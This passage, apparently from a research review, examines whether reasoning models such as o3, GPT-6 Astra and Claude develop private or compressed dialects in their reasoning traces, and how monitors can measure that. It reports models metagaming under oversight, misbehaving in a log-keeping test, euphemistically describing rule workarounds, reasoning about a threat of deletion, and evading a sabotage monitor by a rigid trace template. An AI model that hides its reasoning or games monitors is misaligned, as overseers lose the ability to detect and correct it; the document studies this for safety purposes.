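Schoen attributes these loops mostly to the safety training that came after the checkpoints in the study. In Schoen's reading, traces from before that training already contain words with shifted meanings but lack the extreme repetition. The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on traces, so it directly affected how o3 wrote, and the result surprised Schoen.

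The timing is good evidence that something between those checkpoints and the release made the loops more common. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because nobody has published counts comparing repetition before and after safety training, or explained how that training would produce it. 1a3orn suspects a flaw in OpenAI's training set-up.

Safety training also can't have introduced all the odd words. One trace from the late checkpoint, which had no safety training, contains the phrase "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". At most, safety training made o3's odd wording more frequent.

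nostalgebraist, who re-ran the test of DeepSeek-R1's legibility, agrees that the loops probably do no work and that reinforcement learning did not cause them. But nostalgebraist still finds o3's traces from before safety training much harder to read than those of any other model, including R1-Zero. Something about o3 was unusual even without the loops.

Safety training also changed how much o3 wrote about oversight. In the log-keeping scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of traces to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. In the quiz, though, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

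### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

METR's published excerpts show that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, still wrote in a style like o3's. METR examined 81 of the coding model's traces and found several examples of what it calls non-standard language. In one, the model considered reusing known solutions to programming problems but worried that some might be invalid because of "code illusions". A reader can guess that this means code that looks right but isn't. Another trace, about a trapped executive who was going to delete the model, reads "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". The meaning is clear despite the missing words.

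METR found limited evidence that such language was less common than in GPT-5, but the sample was too small for a confident conclusion. OpenAI had told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide or obscure misaligned reasoning in its traces.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, mixed languages more than two earlier models did. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in its reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (the safety report released with it). The share fell slightly before it jumped, so the models weren't drifting steadily in one direction.

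The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, so a monitor that reads several languages could understand them. They were also more common when the model was stuck in repetitive loops. This suggests that language mixing and looping can have a common cause, although most of the other evidence covers them separately. The measure would miss Spanish or French words, and it can't detect an English word with a new meaning.

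The trace evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card cover monitorability and controllability (how well a model can shape its trace on request). Neither directly measures how readable the traces are.

### GPT-6 Astra's compressed style

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning but found more unclear phrases. It expects some of them, though not all, to make sense to someone with the right context. One example is company jargon for the levels OpenAI uses to classify cybersecurity requests, which an outsider could look up if OpenAI published them.

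The institute analyzed single exchanges, but it also has preliminary evidence that Astra may write less legibly in the later steps of a long task. This resembles how conversation partners shorten their descriptions over successive rounds, but a long task also gives a model more code and intermediate results to refer to. To distinguish these possible causes, the institute would have to check whether Astra had explained its unclear phrases earlier in the same task.

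In OpenAI's own tests, Astra often described getting around the rules of an impossible coding task as an ordinary reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described such workarounds as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI calls Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and less legible, but doesn't consider it clear evidence of deliberate concealment. A euphemism like this can mislead a monitor even when its words have their usual meanings.

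Wording accounts for only a small part of the fall in Astra's monitorability, however. Most of the fall comes from traces that are shorter, or even empty, and leave out the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. In two others the gap remained, at least partly because Astra gave readable, plausible reasons for its answer that left out what had influenced it.

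None of these findings covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

### How o3 compares with the predictions

o3 best fits the prediction that, when length costs nothing, meanings may wander without the text getting shorter. Its vocabulary shifted while trace length in the log-keeping scenario stayed about the same. But this is only a partial match, because OpenAI may have penalised length during the training. The prediction is also an easy one to meet.

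The subject matter also fits, because graders and hidden tests come up in task after task, and a model could form labels for such recurring things without ever defining them. But if the reason were to save words, references to graders and tests should have become shorter, and there is no sign of that in o3. Astra's compressed style is more promising evidence of shortening, although it doesn't show whether references to common things shorten more than references to rare ones.

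In one respect, o3's word use looks more like random drift than a settled convention. Pairs in the picture-matching game agreed on one label for each figure and kept it, but the late o3 checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and its meaning for "Redwood" ranged over deception, evaluation and alignment. Having several names doesn't in itself count against a convention, since "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" may refer to different parts of the oversight.

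The other four predictions remain untested:

- **Whether distinctive words survive.** "Watchers" could be what is left of a longer phrase about people who might be watching. Someone with the earlier checkpoints could look for that phrase.
- **Whether separate runs choose different labels.** The study followed one run. GPT-5 shares "Redwood" and "illusions" with o3, which would count against the prediction if the two models had developed their vocabularies independently. Some outside researchers suspect instead that OpenAI trained later models partly on o3's traces, in which case GPT-5 could have inherited the words.
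- **Whether a reader from the same run understands more.** People struggled with o3's vocabulary, but the study did not test whether another copy of o3 could explain it. In OpenAI's main monitorability tests of Astra, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may share some of Astra's habits. An unrelated monitor might do worse.
- **Whether training for outside readers restores explanations.** o3's safety training acted on its traces, but there is no indication that it rewarded them for being easy to follow.

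The published evidence also depends heavily on what OpenAI chooses to share. METR (2026) saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw traces under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Apollo Research had no access to that model's traces, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from some of Astra's long cybersecurity tasks.

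The choice of which excerpts to publish can make o3's reasoning look more or less strange than it is. 1a3orn at first suspected that the odd words in o3's traces were rare examples picked for effect. After seeing the counts, 1a3orn accepted that the words were very common but still considered the published examples cherry-picked. Those examples come mostly from safety tests, and word counts can't show whether the odd words serve a purpose in everyday tasks. OpenAI has not released o3's checkpoints, so outsiders can't count how often the model used each name for its grader at each stage of training. Those counts could show whether o3 had given its words new meanings or had only started writing more about oversight.

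## Claude's readable traces and what may have kept them so

People on different sides of this debate agree that Claude's reasoning traces are closer to ordinary English than o3's, but they disagree about why. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn think that a model with a good starting point may simply stay readable through reinforcement learning. Bronson Schoen thinks that outcome-based training makes meanings drift by default, and that Claude's traces stayed readable because Anthropic's training acted on them, often by accident. If Schoen is right, we can learn little from Claude about what happens when the reward doesn't depend on the trace.

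The observation that Claude's traces are readable rests mostly on impressions. In the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, one participant remembered the traces of Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 as usually legible, but had never run any counts. According to the system cards for those models, users normally saw the full trace. The later cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 do not include that statement, so people who judge newer Claude models may be reading summaries.

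### Two explanations that are hard to refute

nostalgebraist sees o3 as the exception, not Claude. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and several other families also write traces much closer to ordinary English than o3's, and some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, some other company should have arrived at it with a simple recipe and little concern for readability. DeepSeek's R1-Zero came close to that recipe, and nostalgebraist still finds it more readable than o3.

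This is a weaker claim than saying that models keep good English by default. nostalgebraist thinks the pressure to get answers right does little to determine how readable the reasoning is, so readability depends on the starting model and the details of training. 1a3orn agrees, and expects companies to alternate reinforcement learning with further training on chosen text, which can include reasoning. If so, commercial models may no longer be trained purely on outcomes.

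Schoen's best evidence is that o3's vocabulary shifted before any safety training. Schoen also cites R1-Zero's messy traces and Kirchner and colleagues' finding that making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy. If readability reduces accuracy, training that rewards only accuracy should make traces somewhat less readable. Nobody outside Google or xAI knows what pressure Gemini's or Grok's traces were under, so Schoen doesn't count them as evidence for either side.

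nostalgebraist's objection that hidden countermeasures can explain away any readable trace applies to Claude too. Schoen has a matching complaint. If an unreadable trace means that a company trained its model clumsily, and a readable one means that it fixed the problem, the good-start explanation can't fail either.

Pressure on a trace doesn't reliably make it more readable. OpenAI's safety training on o3's traces, for example, seems to have made loops more common. Schoen replies that training a model to imitate safety examples has different effects from rewarding it through a grader that scores polished text highly. That is reasonable, but it means the explanation has to specify which kind of pressure Claude's traces received, and how much. Anthropic's documents contain some of this information.

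### What Anthropic's graders saw

Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected organisations, that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score text by how good it seems. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

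Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other incidents, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports another. For Opus 4.5, however, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to refrain from training on the trace.

| Model | What is known about its traces in training |
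|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Exposed to the training's oversight, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear |
| Opus 4.5 | Not trained on, according to Anthropic |
| Opus 4.6 | Exposed in under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, and again through the larger error found later |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exposed through the larger error |
| Mythos Preview | Exposed through the larger error, in about 8% of episodes |
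| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Exposed through technical errors in a small fraction of episodes |

These accidents alone are a poor explanation for readable traces. Opus 4.5 apparently had none, and in Mythos Preview they affected only three kinds of task. They also didn't stop Mythos 5's reasoning from becoming, in Anthropic's words, "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

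Inheritance from earlier models is a stronger candidate. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used supervised learning on transcripts from earlier Claude models. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also selected some of the transcripts using filters that could see the traces.

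This makes the two explanations less opposed than they sound. A model that begins by imitating readable traces has a good starting point, as nostalgebraist and 1a3orn suggest, but earlier training pressure may have helped make it good, as Schoen suggests. The remaining dispute is whether reinforcement learning would then erode that readability if nothing else acted on the trace. In DeepSeek's test of a 7-billion-parameter model, the traces started out readable but still mixed languages once training continued without the language reward. That supports Schoen on mixing, but the test did not check for changes of meaning.

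Training on replies could also affect traces indirectly, an effect researchers call spillover. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its output, and sometimes reasons in the output. Training that polishes replies would then polish the traces too. Greenblatt thinks this matters more than the grading accidents, and that it has led Claude to put less of its reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He is guessing about what Claude leaves out, but the same mechanism could also keep its wording conventional.

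### Denser traces in Mythos 5

Dense, jargon-filled text may be harder for people to read without being harder for a model to follow. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 mathematics and physics questions with a limited number of known solution paths, and had a language model check whether the trace mentioned one of them. Among correct answers, Mythos 5's traces did so about as often as those of other recent Claude models. The added jargon had not stopped the language model from finding the main steps, although this is an easy case because well-known theorems have standard names.

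Users posted terse fragments of Claude's reasoning in July 2026, but these are anecdotes and add little to Anthropic's description. None of this evidence covers the traces of Opus 5.5, released in September, or Fable 5.2, released in November.

### OpenAI's parallel disclosure

In the same piece that criticised Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. It had scanned its past runs with software it built to detect training on traces, and found that some runs had exposed the traces to graders. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

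OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight. Showing graders the trace had no easily measured effect on their scores. Monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant through the affected training, and the score was again unaffected when OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI, and said the investigation removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

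The remaining concern is that the training may have suppressed rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down only those, which are 15 in every million trajectories. (Redwood's review gives a share ten times too high.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its general monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood's reviewer tentatively gave a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements.

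A small share of a huge run can still be a lot of training. Redwood guesses the run might have contained ten trillion tokens. OpenAI compared graders and could not rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of their scores, which would be enough to affect up to 1.5 billion tokens. Most of OpenAI's experiments put more samples under such pressure than any released model had received, and the results are reassuring about the properties they measured. Rare admissions might respond to the pressure faster or slower than those properties did.

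OpenAI's two main checks measured scores and detection, so they can't show whether graders made the wording more ordinary. The reviewer also thought inherited traces and spillover might well matter more than the accidents, which is close to Schoen's view of Claude.

### When reward training helps a monitor

Small models allow a cleaner test, because researchers control everything in the reward. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that had already learned to write long traces. They rewarded only the answer and its format. They then added hints to test questions and had a larger model judge from each trace whether the hint had influenced the answer.

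Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60. The gains depended heavily on the training data:

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further change, steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
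| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are peaks, so random variation inflates them slightly. Even so, most of the benefit came early, and better task performance did not reliably bring better monitorability.

Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other data and 600 on instruction following, the larger model's best score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a run without it. The smaller model's best score was 0.57, compared with 0.42. The runs with this extra stage were longer, but gains elsewhere had slowed so much by then that the extra steps alone probably don't explain the difference.

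The smaller model's monitorability averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. This resembles Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that drift accompanies new skills, but Xiong and colleagues attribute it to the model finding too few correct answers to settle into consistent patterns. Monitorability was also higher with a tighter cap on output length, averaging 0.36 at 4,096 tokens and 0.29 at 8,192.

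The gains may partly reflect how the test works. More monitorable models attended more to the question, which contained the hints, and less to the trace when they wrote the answer. They might therefore have mentioned hints more often without relying more on their written reasoning. As a check, Xiong and colleagues altered the end of a trace and tested whether the answer changed to match. The two measures agreed well for the larger model and less consistently for the smaller one.

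This is the closest thing to a direct test of the good-start explanation, and the results mostly support it. Both models began with readable traces, neither was rewarded for keeping them readable, and after training a monitor could usually use the traces at least as well as before. But 800 steps is a short run, and a monitor can spot a mention of a hint even if the model's use of other words has begun to shift.

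### When two rewards conflict

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training, when a reward on the trace will do harm. They separate the reward for the final output from any reward that depends only on the trace's text, then ask whether a single trace could receive both rewards while accurately describing the computation behind the answer.

Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by cheating, and a monitor penalises any trace that mentions cheating. An honest trace of the cheating would be penalised, so the monitor's penalty conflicts with the reward for passing the tests, and the model has an incentive to cheat without writing about it. A reward for writing in capital letters creates no such conflict, because the model can describe its cheating in capitals. A reward for sound reasoning steps can even help, since those steps also lead to better answers.

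The researchers tested the idea by training models on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards but stayed high under the others. The conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to satisfy, which may be why weak or occasional pressure, like the grading accidents, sometimes has no visible effect.

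In the coin task, a length penalty was enough to create the conflict. The model began using abbreviations that made it unclear what it was reasoning about. This is direct evidence that pressure for brevity can produce text an outsider can't interpret, at least when the penalty leaves too little room for a readable solution. The same framework predicts no harm when there is enough room for clear reasoning.

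The framework assumes a transparent starting model and addresses the pressure that rewards put on the trace. If meanings drift simply because no reward keeps them fixed, as Schoen believes, there is no conflict and the framework would not predict the drift.

### Drift without intent

To disguise its reasoning, a model would need some control over how it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured that control in 13 reasoning models with instructions such as avoiding a keyword or using only lowercase letters in their traces. The frontier models complied 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

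One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. This may be partly because the model got worse at following instructions in general. Still, the drop shows that a model can come out of long reward training less able to change its wording on purpose. A model could therefore develop vocabulary like o3's without intending to.

Results from newer models weaken this reassurance. Using a prompt tuned to bring out the ability, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 followed such instructions 30% of the time, Mythos 5 64% and Mythos Preview 78%. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's results depended heavily on the prompt, so the earlier low scores may partly reflect weak prompting.

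Anthropic also searched for an instruction that would help Mythos 5 complete a sabotage task unnoticed. The best one made the model follow a rigid template in its trace, which required no obscure words but left no room to discuss the sabotage. Undetected success rose from near zero to 9.2%.

### Why rewarding readable text is a mixed remedy

A reward for clear English, the obvious remedy for drift, can't favour an honest clarification over an omission, because it depends on the text alone. Suppose a trace contains "the aggregator wants a table", where "aggregator" means the grader, and a readability reward is worth 0.1. The model can get the 0.1 by writing "the grader wants a table", which is exactly what a monitor needs. It can also get the 0.1 by deleting the sentence and leaving a tidy account of the problem.

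The task itself gives some protection. If the model needs the deleted step to reach the answer, leaving it out lowers accuracy and reduces the reward by more than the 0.1. But a model can often decide to please a grader, or notice that it is in a test, without writing the thought down, and then the reward for the answer does nothing to keep that thought in the trace. A readability reward is therefore more likely to preserve the working that a problem requires than the passing remarks about motives that monitors value.

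The effect of pressure on the trace depends on how a developer applies it. A reward purely for plain wording needn't conflict with the task, but a preference model that scores the whole trace may also give lower scores to confessions, doubts or unpleasant plans, because it was trained to favor agreeable text. Schoen thinks developers could probably limit drift with little effort, but that nobody knows how much the remedies would reduce faithfulness, or whether companies would check before using them.

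Training on readable examples before reinforcement learning avoids having to reward the trace throughout the run, but the model also learns to leave out whatever the examples leave out. Instruction-following data, which helped in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, requires no score for the trace. Developers who want to keep traces hidden from graders can also test for leaks. Redwood Research suggests altering a trace, leaving the rest of the attempt unchanged, and checking whether the reward changes. Reading 100 random grader inputs would miss an error as common as Mythos Preview's only about once in 4,000 tries, but would nearly always miss the rarer one in Opus 4.6.

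Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can test whether the model relies on the ordinary meaning of its words. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well. If it had stored information in its exact choice of words, the rewording should have destroyed some of it. The result is good evidence against a private code in that domain, but weaker evidence against a few private labels, since a paraphrase may copy an unfamiliar term unchanged. The test also can't reveal reasoning the model never wrote down, and Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text gives a complete picture of how it reasons.

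## Markers that would show a private dialect forming

Most of the evidence on large models comes from finished systems, or from a few odd words that someone happened to notice. To catch a private dialect while it forms, developers would have to take the same measurements at several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Eight measurements, or markers, would help. Researchers have tried some on reasoning traces, and the others are proposals.

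| Marker | Prediction it tests | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per mention of a recurring thing | References to common things shorten when length is costly | Measured in conversation games, proposed for traces |
| Word frequency relative to ordinary text | Separate runs favour different words | Measured for o3, but not compared across runs |
| Stability of a word's referent | Meanings may wander without a length cost, while a convention settles | Partly measured for o3 |
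| Dropped function words and unattested word pairs | Text gets denser when length is costly | Measured, mostly on replies |
| Gap between outside readers and readers from the same run | Outsiders lose more than insiders | Measured for outside readers only |
| Mutual legibility of separate runs | Separate runs settle on different labels | Measured for small models |
| Accuracy lost after a plain paraphrase | Odd wording carries meaning and isn't residue | Measured |
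| Accuracy restored by a glossary or sample traces | Outsiders fail because they lack meanings they could learn | Proposed |

### Counting words and what they refer to

The most direct way to test for shortening is to count the tokens in each phrase that refers to a given thing. An annotator picks a few things that come up in many problems, such as the tests that submitted code must pass, and marks every phrase that refers to them. The annotator then compares the average length of those phrases with the average at the starting checkpoint, and does the same for things that rarely come up.

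The average can also fall just because a trace mentions something more often. Suppose a model takes 12 tokens to introduce the tests and 3 for each later mention. A trace with two later mentions averages 6 tokens per mention, and one with eight averages 4, even though neither kind of mention has become shorter. Annotators can avoid this false alarm by counting first and later mentions separately. They could also use the marked phrases to check whether the most distinctive word in an early description tends to become the label.

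Software can screen for unusual vocabulary by dividing a word's frequency in the traces by its frequency in ordinary text, but the result depends heavily on the ordinary text chosen. Suppose "hypotenuse" appears 30 times per million words in a model's traces and 0.5 times per million on the web, a ratio of 60. If geometry textbooks use the word 25 times per million, the ratio against them is only 1.2. The starting model's traces on the same problems are a better baseline than the web because they cover the same subjects. If each training run develops its own vocabulary, the lists of overused words should differ between runs.

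A frequent word may still have its usual meaning, so researchers also have to record what it refers to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya did this for "watchers" and three other words in o3's traces. Researchers could also count how often a model uses each name for the same thing, which would be less sensitive to a change of topic than word frequency is. To measure the overlap between two checkpoints, they could work out each name's share of the total at both, take the smaller share, and add these up across all the names.

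Suppose a model calls the grader "grader" 90% of the time and "scoreboard" 10% of the time at one checkpoint, then 40% and 60% at the next. The overlap, which adds the smaller percentage for each word, is 40 + 10 = 50%. If the following checkpoint has 35% and 65%, its overlap with the one before it is 35 + 60 = 95%. A convention should change and then stabilize like this, while random drift should continue. Two samples from the same checkpoint provide a baseline, since even they won't match exactly. Annotators shouldn't know which traces came last, because they may find new meanings where they expect them.

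Dropped words are easier to count. Software can count the articles, conjunctions and other function words per hundred words of a trace, and calculate the share of neighbouring word pairs that never occur in a reference collection. Clark and colleagues used these unattested pairs as one of their difficulty features, with human writing and round-trip translation as baselines, but they studied replies, not traces. For traces, people's rough notes would be a useful extra baseline, because a model that imitates notes will drop words without inventing any. Formulas and code are also likely to cause false alarms, since they contain many pairs that ordinary text doesn't.

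### Why fluent text can still mislead

Developers might hope to avoid all this annotation by measuring how natural a trace looks. The usual measure is perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

Suppose a 20-token sentence uses "aggregator" where most writers would use "grader", and the model assigns "aggregator" half the probability. If the other probabilities stay the same, this substitution raises perplexity by a factor of 2^(1/20), or about 3.5%. In a 1,000-token trace, it raises perplexity by less than 0.1%. A list of chemical names could raise it far more, even if every word kept its usual meaning.

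Perplexity depends on how likely a word is in its context, regardless of what the writer means by it. The two trained agents that used "Mike has a hat" to mean something more specific were reusing a sentence a person had written, so its perplexity stayed the same.

Reward models, which developers use to score how good a text seems, can also miss the problem. Roytburg and colleagues compared these scores with how well weaker models could use the same traces. For individual traces, the correlation was between −0.09 and 0.02, which is close to zero. To find out whether a reader can follow a trace, a developer has to give it to a reader and check.

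### What weaker readers can do with a trace

Roytburg and colleagues did this with 84,396 traces from 12 open models, on problems from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission tests. They took traces that had led to right answers and gave a weaker model longer and longer opening parts of each one. The weaker model continued from there, with up to 1,024 more tokens to reach an answer.

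The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these lengths. Another score measures how evenly the weaker model's first successes are spread along the traces. It is low if the weaker model tends to first succeed at the same stage of each trace. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and some models tie.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker readers | Rank for spreading the help evenly | Rank for brevity |
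|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
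| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Traces from more accurate models tended to help weaker models less (correlation −0.39), although Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 did well on both accuracy and helpfulness. Longer traces tended to help more (correlation 0.68). The rankings barely depended on which weaker model read the traces.

A low rank doesn't show that a model has a private dialect. Magistral Small ranked last and wrote some of the shortest traces, so it may have skipped steps that a weaker model needed while still writing in plain English. The researchers tested only one finished version of each model, so their results can't show whether a model's traces became harder to use during training.

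They did find a link between the transfer score and monitoring. They asked weak models to judge whether a trace was correct, and measured precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong. In mathematics, precision rose with the transfer score, with a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for models' own errors. Controlling for length reduced these correlations to 0.84 and 0.48.

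For GPT-OSS-120B, a score that combines precision with the share of wrong traces caught fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on the model's own errors. The score for DeepSeek-R1 fell only from 0.90 to 0.85.

On the law school puzzles with planted errors, the monitor made fewer false accusations when traces had higher transfer scores, but it didn't catch more of the errors. On the science questions, no link remained after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because a small model can't check facts it doesn't know. An outside reader can therefore fail because it doesn't know the subject, and anyone looking for a dialect has to rule that out.

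### OpenAI's monitorability score

OpenAI measures monitorability more directly, with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some make one change to a task, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, which experts have listed, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated.

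The score is g-mean², which Xiong and colleagues used. It is the share of true cases caught multiplied by the share of other cases correctly cleared. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

The scores stayed fairly stable in OpenAI's two large training runs, which is reassuring about the behaviours tested. But scores can stay stable while words change meaning, because a monitor can detect cheating from one plain sentence even if the words around it have drifted. The score can also fall when no word has changed meaning. OpenAI found that longer traces are easier to monitor, so a length penalty could lower the score just by making the model write less. Researchers would have to compare traces of similar length to use the score as a sign of drift.

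OpenAI lists several ways reinforcement learning might reduce monitorability: limits on length, an incentive to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to lead to low rewards, and random drift from noise in the training updates. The overall score can't show which of these is responsible.

### Information that a monitor can't use

A trace can contain a great deal of information and still be useless to a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, separate the possible reasons. They call the question X, the trace Z, the output O and the property that the monitor looks for Y. Mutual information, written I, is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

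I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The left side is everything the trace reveals about the output to someone who already knows the question. It is the sum of what the trace reveals about the property and what it reveals about the rest of the output. If a trace settles every variable name in a program but gives no clue about whether the program will cheat on its tests, the total is large but useless to a monitor looking for cheating. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

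Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the trace can raise the accuracy of even a perfect monitor by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)), compared with reading only the question. If a trace carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, it can add at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points.

Real monitors fall short of this limit for two reasons. An information gap arises when the monitor can't work out from the trace what the model will do, and a private dialect widens this gap. Elicitation error arises when the monitor would fail to recognise the property even if it knew the output, and this error increases when the output is code that is hard to judge. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are not good at hiding information in text.

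They also propose a reward that raises the mutual information between trace and output. It favours traces that make the model's output more probable than other traces for the same question do. In their experiments, it generally made monitors more accurate. But the reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a private label that works as well for the model would earn the same reward as plain English. Developers who use this reward would still need to test whether outside readers can understand the traces.

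### A worked reader gap

Anwar and colleagues point out that a monitor that could use the model's own predictions about what it will do next would have no information gap. A reader from the same training run is therefore a good standard of comparison for an outside reader. If the two are about equally capable, a growing difference between them suggests that the outside reader is missing the meanings of words.

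The numbers below are invented. Two models read the first part of each trace, without the question, and guess its final answer. The traces come from checkpoints at the start, middle and end of training. The same-run reader is always the last checkpoint, and the outside reader is always the same unrelated model of similar ability. As a control, the outside reader also does the test with plain solutions people wrote for the same problems.

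| Invented case | Outside reader | Same-run reader | Gap | Outside reader, plain solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private convention | 80%, 71%, 60% | 82%, 82%, 81% | 2, 11, 21 | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Harder problems | 80%, 71%, 60% | 82%, 73%, 62% | 2, 2, 2 | 80%, 71%, 60% |
| Meaningless text in the traces | 80%, 71%, 60% | 82%, 73%, 62% | 2, 2, 2 | 80%, 80%, 80% |

The outside reader's scores are identical in all three cases, so a developer who tested only outsiders couldn't tell the cases apart. The gap between the two readers' scores grows only when the run has developed a private convention. Harder problems, which can appear if the traces come from training that gets harder over time, lower every reader's scores, including those for plain solutions. Meaningless text also lowers both readers' scores, but the plain solutions stay as easy to follow as before.

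Chance can also produce a gap. With 400 traces at each checkpoint, the margin of error on each gap is about plus or minus 6 points, so chance could explain the starting gap of 2 points but not the gap of 21.

A more likely false alarm occurs when the same-run reader guesses well because it shares the writer's habits, including its mistakes, rather than because it has learned what the odd words mean. Researchers could check by replacing one odd label with a label for something else. If the same-run reader's guesses change and the outside reader's don't, the label probably has a meaning that only the same-run reader has learned. A gap between the readers could still come from random drift, because a model can learn meanings that arose by accident during its run. The overlap between names at successive checkpoints would help show whether those meanings had settled.

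Nobody appears to have tracked this gap during an ordinary reinforcement learning run. Measuring it can evidently detect a code when there is one. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Stickland and Korbak in which a model trained to write hidden messages in its traces was the best monitor of those traces.

### Whether the dialect belongs to one run

If a gap appears, researchers can test whether other runs from the same starting model share the dialect by having each run read its own traces and every other run's. In the invented example, suppose each run scores 81% on its own traces and outside readers score 60%. If the runs score 62% on each other's traces, each has its own labels. A score of 79% would mean the runs have changed in the same direction, so one could be used to interpret another's traces.

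Sullivan and Koller did not report how well any run read its own traces, so their results can't separate these possibilities. A useful baseline is how well the runs read the starting model's traces. False alarms would come mainly from runs that solve problems by different methods. A run that uses algebra may be poor at predicting where a trial-and-error trace is going, even if every word in it is plain. Comparing only traces that use the same method would reduce this risk. If the runs have all narrowed to one solution, as Qwen's may have, the test can miss a real dialect.

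### Rewriting the trace in plain English

A paraphrase can test whether a model depends on its exact words. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, have another model reword a trace without changing its meaning. They then compare the probability of the original answer before rewording, p, with its probability afterwards, q:

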